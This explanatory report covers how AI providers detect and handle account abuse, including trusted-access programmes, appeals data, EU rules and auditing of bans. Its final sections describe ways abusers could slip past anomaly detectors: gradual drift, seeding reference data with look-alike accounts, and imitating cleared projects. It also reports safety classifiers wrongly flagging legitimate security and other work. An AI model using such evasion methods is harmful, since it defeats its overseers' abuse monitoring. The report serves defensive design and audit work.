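| Report to the authorities | Specific evidence of a crime or a danger to people | Send a correction | The authorities act before the correction arrives |

This order reflects how much each response usually burdens an innocent user, but there are exceptions. Falling back on a single request may delay a user by a few seconds, while a question that requires a passport or a client's contract can take days to answer.

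When a provider watches an account, strangers read the customer's private work, and the customer can't correct a misunderstanding they don't know about. Providers may overlook these harms because customers don't notice the watching, just as they don't notice when a provider logs an alert. Analysts will also find more to question in an account if they read it every day. They can check for this by reading a few ordinary accounts in the same field.

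Limiting one capability can leave most of a project intact. For example, a provider could stop an agent from connecting to outside computers but still let it read code and write reports. OpenAI can also slow requests down, which is useful for agents. If a suspicious job runs at a tenth of its normal speed, analysts have ten times as long to review it before it finishes, and an honest customer gets the results late instead of losing them.

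Reporting someone to the authorities is the hardest step to undo, because an agency that has opened a file may keep it. Where the law lets the provider decide whether to report, a report should separate what the customer did from what the analyst thinks it means.

### Why a score should not trigger a ban

In the running example, a provider that banned every account the first test flagged would ban about 111 honest customers for each abuser. If it waited until after the second test to ban accounts, it would still ban nearly three honest customers for each abuser.

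A ban also ends the activity that might have shown the provider its mistake. If the anomaly score is the only evidence, the provider can tell the customer only that their use was unusual, which an honest customer can't dispute because it's true.

When the possible loss is enormous, the expected-cost rule can favour a ban even if abuse is unlikely. But a short hold stops an abuser just as completely while someone reviews the case. Take the 100 biology accounts in the earlier queue, of which ten were abusive and would each cause a loss of 10,000 if left alone. Suppose an honest user loses 100 from a wrongful ban and 3 from a four-hour hold. Banning all 100 accounts would cause the 90 honest users a total loss of 9,000, while holding and reviewing the accounts would cause them a total loss of 270, if the reviewers make no mistakes.

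If the reviewers wrongly clear one abuser who then does the full damage, the total rises to 10,270, which is higher than the total from banning everyone. With these figures, the hold is better only if reviewers miss fewer than about 9% of abusers. A provider should therefore keep watching the accounts it clears quickly, to have a second chance to catch a mistake.

Pausing an account before review makes sense when the harm could be complete before an analyst reads the alert. In the three-hour cloud break-in from Anthropic's threat report, a review the next morning would have been too late. Software could pause an account automatically if it has a high anomaly score and there is also a direct sign of serious harm, such as an agent sending commands to a hospital's live systems, but not if the only other evidence is a second anomaly measure.

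During the hold, the provider should save the agents' work and tell the customer. The hold should end after a few hours unless a person extends it, so the provider needs reviewers at night, when many automated jobs run. A suspicious grant application or plan for months of laboratory work rarely needs a hold, because analysts have time to investigate first.

### Anthropic's four categories of cyber use

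Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 sort computer security requests into four categories, each with its own response:

| Category | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block all requests |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
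| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, working out how malware operates | Allow, and treat any block as a probable mistake |

Anthropic prohibits the first group because attackers gain far more from it than defenders do. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of these techniques. For example, a tester might try to avoid detection to check whether a client's alarms work.

For high-risk dual use, Anthropic says the difference between legitimate and harmful work is who is doing it and with what authorisation. A classifier can't determine either from the request, so it blocks everyone. An investigation or an advance check can therefore help honest users most in this category.

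Benign and prohibited uses can be closely related. Anthropic treats reverse engineering malware as benign but prohibits modifying or debugging it, and an analyst may have to modify a sample to make it run in a test environment. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page warned that the classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on its generally available models. A customer doing work that Anthropic considers benign may therefore still need special permission to do it without interruptions.

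The categories could also help a provider decide how to respond to an anomaly. If a user suddenly debugs ten times as much code as usual, a log entry is probably enough. If a penetration tester switches from one client's systems to 30 organisations in different countries, an analyst should ask who authorised the work.

Some alerts reveal a new way around the safeguards that other people could copy. Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating such jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, regardless of the other factors. A high rating is a reason to fix the safeguard quickly, but it is weak evidence that the customer who found the jailbreak meant harm, because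 that customer may be a researcher. Anthropic has a programme through which researchers can submit jailbreaks for review.

### Trusted access to Claude

Trusted access lets a provider check a customer before an alert instead of after one. Ordinary customers don't need it to review code or fix known flaws. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company has offered three tiers since October 2026, all covering its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models:

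| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | What Anthropic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that reported flaws are real | Identity or business registration, the applicant's work, account security |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | The same, plus evidence of professional security testing and stricter internal controls |
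| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | The same controls and more, authority to test these systems, and an in-depth review with the US government |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one recognised credential, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published software flaw. A smaller firm without a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

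Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. By default, approval covers only independent bug hunting and work on the customer's own code, products and systems. A testing firm needs another approval before it can use the access for client work, which is most of its business.

Anthropic still monitors verified customers. It normally requires them to let it retain their data and, by default, to let people review automated flags. Some organisations with an existing exemption can keep zero data retention. Extortion, attacks that overload a service, and mass destruction of data remain prohibited at every tier, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

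Biologists had to wait longer. In late August 2026, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models, but it had begun enrolling participants in an access programme it was setting up with the US government. Anthropic says its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. This gives researchers a way around the restrictions that made Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology.

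### Trusted access at OpenAI

When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, it warned that its automated monitors might affect legitimate security work while it calibrated them. Defenders still faced high refusal rates in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI had just delayed its Astra model because the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, and was giving vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

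The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Individuals can apply if they are at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and writing exploits, and includes models specialised for security. It requires stronger verification, and only business and enterprise organisations can apply.

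The two companies treat individuals differently. Anthropic includes Mythos 5.2 in its lowest tier, but OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on its newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, for customers who have only Daybreak Blue. An independent researcher approved by both companies can therefore do defensive work with fewer interruptions on Mythos 5.2, but usually not on OpenAI's best model.

OpenAI leaves the wider permissions off until an organisation enables them for particular users or projects, and in its programming app the user must also switch them on. OpenAI treats exceeding a system owner's permission as abuse, so a contract to test one system doesn't cover testing another. Other safeguards still apply, and approval doesn't include zero data retention. A customer that uses the specialised GPT-6 Cyber model with zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's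 system for finding abuse in data it doesn't hold.

OpenAI has long acknowledged a similar problem in biology. On its page about the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for selected institutions, it says its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a programme for organisations that use its general models. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their research must fit the institution's mission. Approved uses can include vaccine development, genomics and supervised teaching.

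The institution also does some of the monitoring. OpenAI's terms require the institution to name a person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme, and to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can demand more documents, add limits, or suspend access.

*GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access to OpenAI's specialist biology models. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and Research covers frontier biology. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly, even though the work is more routine. Research requires additional review, so OpenAI may be relying more on checks before approval and less on monitoring afterwards. Academic labs at US universities can apply through their lead scientist, and other organisations need a business or enterprise agreement.

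### What verification does not solve

Verification works best for people with recognised credentials in established fields. A hospital's security team, for example, can prove who it is and which systems it owns, and is then interrupted less often. But honest people who can't get verified may end up worse off than before.

Suppose 10,000 honest security researchers and 100 attackers use a service, and verification admits 80% of the researchers and 10% of the attackers. About 1 in 800 of the 8,010 verified users is an attacker, compared with 1 in 101 of all users before verification. The unverified group contains 2,000 honest researchers and 90 attackers, or about 1 attacker in 23 users. Those 2,000 researchers haven't changed their work, but they now belong to a group where attackers are more than four times as common as before. A provider that scores them by that group's base rate will treat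 them with more suspicion.

Many honest people could be in that group. Individuals can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access or for Daybreak Red. A student under 18 can't get Daybreak Blue, and a new testing firm may have to wait a year for Red Team Access. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

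Requiring applicants to describe their use in advance is a particular problem for new kinds of work. Under OpenAI's terms for biology research, a customer may do only the work described in its approved application and must report material changes. These terms suit a laboratory with a fixed plan, but they would have been awkward for a project like Anthropic's enzyme search, in which an agent noticed the most interesting result during a side investigation.

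Verified users can also do harm. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases were at real institutions and might pass a check of identity and affiliation. In the example above, ten attackers got through. If wider permissions let each of them do ten times as much damage, those ten could do as much as all 100 could before. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

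Thieves also have more reason to steal a verified account than an ordinary one, because they can do more with it. Both companies have responded with stricter sign-in rules. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic's Defense Access will no longer allow API keys, which are passwords that let software use a model. OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical security key and turns off password sign-in. This makes theft harder, but an honest user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account for good.

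To reach some of the people left out, a provider could approve a single project instead of a person or an institution. For example, an independent researcher might get a month's access for one described task, with an outside expert vouching for it and analysts watching more closely than usual.

### Researchers who lost access in August 2026

On August 19, 2026, users began reporting on OpenAI's community forum that they had lost access to Daybreak Blue. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user had passed verification on August 11, and another's access had lasted more than a month. Several said they had received no warning, and the website showed them an invitation to start verification as if they had never done it.

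SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that five researchers told TechCrunch they had lost access. OpenAI blamed a technical error and denied that it was deliberately tightening the programme. Its help page said OpenAI had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts, and "This was our error". That suggests the fault may have let some people through without a proper check, but OpenAI didn't say what had gone wrong or how many accounts it affected.

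The fix led to more complaints. OpenAI emailed the affected users and asked them to verify again, but several said the new check rejected them or would not start. One said three rejections had locked them out. According to another, support staff confirmed the technical issue and told them to reapply, then said staff could not restore the old approval or change the new rejection.

At the time, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification. By November it allowed another attempt in some cases, though support staff still couldn't override or explain a decision. These are users' own reports, and some of those users may not have met the rules. Even so, verification can be at fault, so a provider shouldn't treat a failed check or a lost approval as evidence of abuse. It could also leave existing access in place during a recheck unless it has a specific reason to suspect the account.

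### Whether to tell the user

A provider can also restrict someone without telling them. Anthropic faced objections in June 2026 over safeguards in Fable 5 that users could not see, and then changed its approach.

The case for hiding a safeguard is that an attacker who can see which wordings are blocked can keep adjusting a harmful request until it gets through. If the system instead gives a weaker answer without saying so, the attacker may not realise there is a safeguard to get around.

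But an honest user may not notice a hidden restriction either. A scientist who thinks a strong model analysed their data may trust a mistake that a weaker one made. They also won't know to ask for a review or switch to another provider. The provider then hears fewer complaints about false alarms, so its safeguard looks more accurate than it is. Secrecy may mislead honest users more than attackers, because a determined attacker can test for a restriction by asking questions they already know the answers to, which most honest users have no reason to do.

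A provider can avoid much of this by telling users that a restriction applied and what general subject it covered, without revealing what triggered it. By August, Anthropic was describing Fable 5's biology fallback as visible to users. OpenAI's systems can also display a message when they have sent a request to another model or temporarily limited access.

Monitoring doesn't change the answers a customer receives, so a provider can disclose it in its terms without announcing each investigation. The provider may also need to delay an explanation briefly if giving one would let a suspect destroy evidence or finish an attack.

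### A new project from an unknown laboratory

Suppose a four-person company is looking for a blood pressure drug in centipede venom. It registered five months ago, has published nothing, and has a one-page website. On Monday night it uses 60 agents to compare thousands of venom molecules, and by morning its account has the highest anomaly score on the service.

The score alone justifies a log entry. A model's summary then identifies the subject as toxins, so the provider decides to watch the account for two weeks. The biology classifier has already switched the company's molecule-design requests to a weaker model, and the company has received a message about the switch. The company's agents still use the stronger model to read papers and sort data.

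On Tuesday an analyst writes down two explanations: the company may be developing a medicine, as scientists did when they used snake venom to develop captopril, or it may be trying to make a poison. The company's lack of a record hardly favours either explanation, because every new laboratory lacks one. The analyst asks the company what would make a molecule a good candidate and who outside the company knows about the project. A drug developer should want a wide gap between the dose that helps and the dose that harms. A well-prepared liar could say the same, but the analyst can more easily check the answer about who knows of the project.

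The founder names a university hospital that has agreed to test promising molecules. The analyst finds the hospital's phone number independently, and a cardiologist there confirms both the company and the project. In the earlier queue, 10% of the biology accounts were abusive, and confirmation like this reduced the odds of abuse by a factor of ten, so the chance of abuse is now about 1%. The provider lets the company use the stronger model for molecular design on this project, marks the project as cleared so it stops setting off alerts, and keeps watching for the rest of the two weeks.

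At 2 a.m. on Friday, requests start arriving from a new network, including one for instructions on releasing a toxin in a crowded building. Software immediately puts the account on hold and saves the agents' work. The analyst on duty phones the founder, who says the requests aren't the company's. A guilty founder would also deny sending them, so the analyst checks the log. The company's usual computers were still running the venom comparison when the new requests came in. The new network is also linked to three accounts that the provider banned last month for using stolen API keys.

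The company replaces its key and gets its account back at 6 a.m., and the venom comparison finishes four hours late. The provider blocks the thief's network and reports the threat to the police, giving them the connection data and stating clearly that the company is a victim.

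## How to find and correct wrong decisions

Even a careful provider will sometimes ban an honest customer or miss an abuser. It can find some of the wrongful bans through appeals, because the customers know they were banned and have a reason to object. It will learn almost nothing about missed abuse this way, because an abuser who wasn't caught has nothing to appeal.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

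Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). The table also includes its earlier figures, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned bans | Appeals that succeeded | Overturned bans as a share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
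| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, Anthropic's bans rose about eightfold, overturned bans rose about 25-fold, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%. The previous high was 4%, in figures Anthropic published in February 2025. The company doesn't explain the change. A new detector may have made more mistakes, reviewers may have become more willing to restore accounts, or Anthropic may have been banning people for different reasons.

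In August 2025, Anthropic said its bans were for breaches of its Usage Policy. By January 2026, it also cited its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. This broader wording probably doesn't explain the jump, because it already covered the second half of 2025, when only 3% of appeals succeeded.

A customer can appeal a ban by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form, and Anthropic's safeguards team can then investigate further. Anthropic warns on its help page that replies are slower because of a recent launch. Honest early users are also most likely to look suspicious around a launch. If Anthropic has paused an organisation because of unusual activity, members can click a button to request a review. Banned users can still export their data, though Anthropic may limit what they get, depending on the violation.

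One successful appeal can help a provider find many other wrong bans. Suppose a faulty rule bans 1,000 people who all followed the same tutorial. If 3.5% of them appeal, as in Anthropic's latest figures, the provider hears from only 35. To find the other 965, it has to work out why those 35 were banned and search for accounts banned for the same reason. The provider should also remove the mistaken bans from the examples it uses to train classifiers, and send a correction to anyone it told about the banned customers.

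### Why appeals don't give the error rate

Calculating a false positive rate for bans requires the number of legitimate accounts, but Anthropic's figures cover only banned accounts. Anyone who knew whether each ban was correct could use those figures to calculate the share of bans that are wrong, but appeals don't provide that information.

Few banned customers appeal, so appeals give only a rough idea of how many bans were wrong. If everyone whom Anthropic wrongly banned in early 2026 had appealed, and reviewers had judged every case correctly, 42,000 bans would have been wrong, or 0.37%. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as appealed bans, the number would be 1.2 million, or 10.6%. Honest customers probably appeal more often than spammers do, which would make 1.2 million too high. But some honest customers don't appeal, because they switch to a rival or never see the message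 about the ban, which would make 42,000 too low.

Automated accounts distort the percentage further. Suppose scripts had created 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts and people had created the other 1.4 million. The 42,000 overturned bans would then be 3% of the bans on people's accounts. If Anthropic had also banned another 10 million spam accounts, the 0.37% would have dropped to about 0.2%, even though just as many honest customers would have lost access.

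Reviewers also make mistakes. If they restored every honest customer who appealed, but also 5% of the abusers who appealed, only about 23,000 of the 42,000 restored accounts belonged to honest customers. If they restored no abusers but only half of the honest customers who appealed, 84,000 honest customers appealed and 42,000 of them are still banned.

### Figures from other companies

OpenAI publishes less about its bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of government requests for data and of child-safety reports, but no totals for bans or appeals. The company's filings under EU law do include data on complaints. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that these filings count warnings as suspensions, and that one piece of content can produce several recorded actions. The number of suspensions therefore doesn't show how many people lost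 access.

Social media companies have more data, though it is only loosely comparable. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them. Independent dispute bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025.

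Anthropic's lower reversal rate of 11% doesn't mean its decisions are better. A dispute on social media may concern one post that a reviewer can read in a minute, while a ban from an AI service may depend on weeks of activity. A low reversal rate can also mean that reviewers are reluctant to overturn a colleague's decision.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, gives some users a right to an explanation and a review. The text published by the Council of the European Union places different duties on different kinds of service:

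| Duty | Who has it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Services that store users' information | The facts behind the decision, any use of automation, the rule the user broke and how to challenge the decision |
| Complaints (Article 20) | Online platforms, except small firms | At least six months to complain free of charge, and a decision that qualified staff supervise |
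| Outside settlement (Article 21) | Online platforms, except small firms | A non-binding decision from an independent body, normally within 90 days |
| Yearly report (Article 15) | Online intermediaries in general, except small firms | Numbers of complaints and reversals, and indicators of how accurate automated tools are |

Telling a customer only about "unusual activity" would probably not satisfy Article 17, which requires reasons to be as precise as reasonably possible. But the article applies when a provider restricts someone because the information they supplied is illegal or breaks the provider's terms, so a pause based only on odd hours and heavy use may fall outside it. The article also exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, which means many spammers get no explanation.

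How much of the EU Digital Services Act applies to AI services is partly unsettled. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information at a user's request and spreads it to the public. OpenAI's public catalogue of custom chatbots fits that definition better than a private conversation does. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the Act. OpenAI's report covers ChatGPT, its search function, custom chatbots, a developer forum and the video generator Sora, and says users may challenge "certain" decisions.

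On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports about 185.6 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, while Anthropic says its own services fall well below the threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules, which include risk assessments and independent audits.

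ChatGPT's designation as a search engine under the DSA doesn't in itself give banned users a right to complain, because Article 20 applies to platforms rather than search engines. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it remains to be seen whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. Anomaly monitoring mostly concerns private conversations and agents' work, so the people it affects may have weaker rights than someone who posts a video on a platform.

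Even a clear legal duty may produce little useful information. The Act requires yearly reports to include indicators of automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. In its report for 2024, OpenAI reported a 42% improvement in an internal test of its new moderation model, but readers can't work out from that figure how many decisions were wrong. OpenAI also said that people review appeals and that human raters periodically check the systems' outputs, but it did not publish what the raters found.

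A service can have a complaints process that works badly. The consultancy KPMG compared audits of large services and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties, especially complaint handling.

### The selective-labels problem

A provider usually learns the truth only about accounts it has investigated. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the general difficulty using bail decisions. Courts can see whether a released defendant returns for trial, but nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have. Outcomes are therefore known only for the defendants judges chose to release, and software that predicts those outcomes well may do badly on everyone else.

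In the running example of a service with 10 million accounts, 1,000 are abusive and the first test flags 900 of them. If analysts investigate every flagged account and no others, they will find only those 900 abusers, so the test will seem to catch 100% of abusers when it really catches 90%. A much worse test that flagged only 100 of the 1,000 would also seem to catch 100%.

Medical researchers call a similar mistake verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test for a disease only to selected patients, such as those who tested positive earlier. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work on this bias from 1983 and a more recent finding that testing a model only on patients with known outcomes can give a badly misleading estimate of its performance.

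Reweighting, which Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried on card payments, can correct for the missing outcomes only if every case has some chance of being investigated. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because people always decide some kinds of case the same way. If analysts never open low-scoring accounts, they have no results from those accounts to weight more heavily.

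The correction also fails if analysts choose cases for reasons they don't record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses judges who know things about a defendant that are not in the data. An analyst who reviews an account because of a tip or a hunch is also acting on something that is not in the data. Choosing some accounts at random avoids both problems, because every account then has a known chance of selection that doesn't depend on the analyst's opinion.

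### Checking a random sample of bans

Suppose a provider picks 500 of its bans at random, and reviewers who had no part in the original decisions find that 25 were wrong. The estimated error rate is 25/500, or 5%. The usual formula for a 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share that were wrong and n is the size of the sample. Here it gives 5% plus or minus 1.9 percentage points, or roughly 3 to 7%.

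The precision depends almost entirely on sample size, so 500 cases are about as informative for 11 million bans as for 50,000. A 5% error rate among the bans Anthropic issued in early 2026 would have meant about 570,000 wrongful bans, nearly 14 times as many as it overturned. Reviewing 500 accounts at three hours each would take 1,500 hours, which is a small effort for a company that bans millions.

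The formula accounts only for random sampling error, not for reviewers' mistakes. Reviewers will be unable to settle some of the 500 cases, and the provider should report these separately. If they couldn't decide 40 cases, the error rate in the sample is between 5%, if all 40 bans were right, and 13%, if all 40 were wrong. Having two people judge each case independently shows how often the answer depends on the reviewer.

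The provider has to save the evidence before it is deleted. OpenAI normally deletes its business customers' abuse-monitoring logs within 30 days, so an auditor who picks accounts at the end of the year may find few logs left. A provider could sample a few bans each week and keep the relevant records until the audit is finished. It should also keep evidence that might favour the customer, as well as the conversations that led to the ban.

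A sample of all bans will include too few users from small groups to estimate how often those groups are wrongly banned. If 1% of the banned accounts belonged to biologists, a sample of 500 would contain only about five of them. The provider can sample another 200 bans of biologists alone. If 20 of those were wrong, the error rate for biologists would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 14%. When calculating the overall error rate, the provider has to weight biologists as 1% of bans, or their higher rate will make the average too high.

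### Looking for missed abuse

Random sampling works much less well for finding abuse the detector missed, because that abuse is so rare. In the running example, the first test leaves about 9.9 million accounts unflagged, including the 100 abusers it missed. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged accounts would contain 0.1 abusers on average, so about nine in ten such samples would contain none. To find ten abusers, analysts would have to check about 990,000 accounts. At five minutes each, that would take 82,500 hours, or about 40 years of one person's work.

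A provider can improve its chances by drawing more of the sample from accounts that scored just below the threshold. In this invented example, 60 of the 100 missed abusers are in the top 1% of unflagged accounts, and analysts again check 10,000 accounts:

| Anomaly score | Accounts | Missed abusers | Accounts checked | Abusers found, on average | Abusers that each one found represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
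| Top 1% | 99,000 | 60 | 6,000 | 3.6 | 16.5 |
| Next 9% | 891,000 | 30 | 3,000 | 0.1 | 297 |
| Lowest 90% | 8,909,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 8,909 |

The analysts now find 3.7 abusers on average instead of 0.1. The last column gives the estimate for the whole service based on these findings. Each account in the top band had a 6,000 in 99,000 chance of selection, so each abuser found there counts as 16.5 abusers in the estimate. The weighting is needed because top-band accounts make up 60% of the sample but only 1% of the unflagged accounts.

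Suppose analysts find four abusers in the top band and none below it. They would estimate 4 × 16.5, or 66 missed abusers, when the true number is 100. Most samples will underestimate the number because they contain no abusers from the lower bands. A rare sample will include an abuser from the lowest band, which will raise the estimate by 8,909. The method is right on average over many samples, but a provider has only one. By the rule of three, finding no abuse in 1,000 accounts from the lowest band is compatible with up to about 27,000 abusers there.

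The method also depends on the score being somewhat informative about the abuse. A nearest-neighbour detector gives low scores to a ring of similar accounts, so sampling from just below its threshold would miss the ring. Analysts could choose part of the sample with a different tool, such as a classifier for harmful subjects or a search for dense clusters.

Some accounts may have no chance of selection. If a customer's contract prevents staff from reading its conversations, the provider cannot use reweighting to estimate how much abuse they contain. The provider should leave such customers out of the estimate and say how much of its traffic they account for.

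Planting test cases is a way to measure detection with less work. Testers open accounts, safely imitate abuse and check whether the monitoring flags them, much as Anthropic's testers did without knowing about its nuclear classifier. If the system caught 40 of 50 such accounts, its detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69 to 91%. That rate applies only to the kinds of abuse the testers thought of, so it is a poor guide to how well the system would detect new kinds.

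Random audits also intrude on the privacy of the 10,000 people in the sample, nearly all of whom are honest. A model could screen the conversations first and send reviewers only the worrying ones, but the audit would then miss whatever the model missed. To catch some of these misses, people would still have to read a small random share of the conversations the model judged harmless.

### Clio's audit of Anthropic's classifiers

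Anthropic has used Clio, its tool for grouping conversations into clusters by topic, to look for mistakes in its safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues took a random sample of Claude.ai conversations and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. They compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. A cluster with many flags and a low rating probably contained false positives, while one with few flags and a high rating probably contained missed violations.

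The ratings and the flag rates had a correlation of 0.71, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in the ratings therefore account for about half of the variation in flag rates between clusters (0.71 squared is about 0.5). This is fairly good agreement, but the correlation doesn't measure how often the classifiers were wrong. It would have been the same if they had flagged exactly half as many conversations in every cluster.

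The disagreements were more useful. The classifiers wrongly flagged programming questions about security or networking, which is further evidence that safeguards burden honest security work. They also flagged conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, as well as job applications, perhaps because a CV contains many personal details and Anthropic bans using Claude to track people.

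The classifiers missed some violations, including translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play. A missed flag doesn't necessarily mean Claude gave a harmful answer, since it may have refused the request.

The main weakness of this audit is that it treated Claude's ratings as correct. The classifiers were also built from Claude models, so both could make the same mistake. If both rated ordinary virology as dangerous, virology would have many flags and a high concern rating, and the comparison would not reveal the error. Tamkin and colleagues reported that the ratings were highly reliable in tests, but those tests can't cover every new kind of legitimate work.

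An audit could reduce this problem by having people read random conversations both from clusters where the model and the classifiers agree and from clusters where they disagree. For virology, at least one reader should be a virologist. A provider could also compare clusters' anomaly scores with human ratings. Clusters that are very unusual but not at all concerning would be a good place to look for legitimate new uses.

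### Adding an accepted use to the reference data

Once analysts have cleared a new kind of work, the detector should stop flagging it. The simplest way is to add the cleared activity to the reference data, but this can also hide abuse. Suppose the detector scores each session by its average distance to the ten nearest reference sessions, and analysts add all 60 agent sessions from the centipede venom company. Any later session that closely resembles them will have at least ten close neighbours and therefore a low score, whoever runs it. Someone planning to make a poison could then escape notice by imitating the company's work.

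A provider can reduce this risk by separating the approval of one customer from the acceptance of a method:

1. Record what the analysts cleared, including the purpose, the tools and the expected volume.
2. Stop anomaly alerts for that project for a fixed time, such as 90 days, but leave the checks for harmful content on. A request about releasing toxin in a crowded building would still raise an alert.
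3. Add examples to the general reference data only after several unrelated customers, whose identity and purpose analysts have checked, do the same kind of work.
4. Before using the new version, run it on old cases of confirmed abuse and on old cases that analysts cleared.

The last step shows whether the update makes the detector miss more abuse. If the old version flagged 45 of 50 known abusers and 30 of 100 cleared projects, and the new one flags 44 of the abusers and 12 of the projects, most providers would accept the change. If the new version flags only 30 of the abusers, the added examples have probably made too wide a range of activity look normal. The analysts should keep some old cases out of tuning and use them for this test, because a detector tuned on the test cases may do well on those and poorly on others.

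Customers' privacy also limits what a provider can keep. If the provider has promised to delete the original conversations, it could keep a general description of the method instead. The description needs enough detail to distinguish the accepted work from harmful work on the same subject.

### Abusers who change slowly

Suppose a detector flags any account whose use is more than 1.5 times the previous week's. An abuser who increases use by 10% a week will never trigger it, but after a year will be using the service about 142 times as much as at the start. An abuser can hide a change in subject matter the same way, by moving from routine biology towards dangerous work in small enough steps.

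The provider can also compare the account with an older baseline that doesn't update by itself, such as its use when someone last reviewed it. If the limit is five times that baseline, the abuser in the example will reach it after 17 weeks. A growing company will reach it too, so the provider can then use an analyst or an automated question to find out what has changed. The current level becomes the new baseline only if the answer is satisfactory.

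An abuser could also influence the shared reference data by opening many accounts that do harmless work resembling the planned abuse. Automated updates would gradually treat that kind of activity as ordinary. Waiting for several customers to adopt a method doesn't help if one person controls them all, so analysts need to check that the customers are real and unrelated.

### What an auditor should ask for

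An auditor should begin by asking for figures that don't depend only on cases the provider chose to investigate.

| Measure | Where it comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of honest users flagged | Alerts that reviewers found to be wrong, divided by the number of honest users in the group | The provider may not know which group a user belongs to |
| Precision of alerts | A random sample of alerts | Reviewers may count harmless but unusual work as a correct alert |
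| Share of bans that are wrong | A random sample of bans | The provider may leave out cases it couldn't settle |
| Detection rate | Planted accounts | Testers mostly imitate abuse they already know about |
| Estimated missed abuse, with its range | A weighted sample of unflagged accounts | The range can be enormous |
| Time until an honest user regains access | Case records, including the slowest tenth | People who gave up don't appear |
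| Repeat alerts after clearance | Accounts that analysts have marked as cleared | The number also falls if exemptions are too broad |
| Share of traffic the audit can't examine | Contracts and retention settings | Abuse may be more common there |

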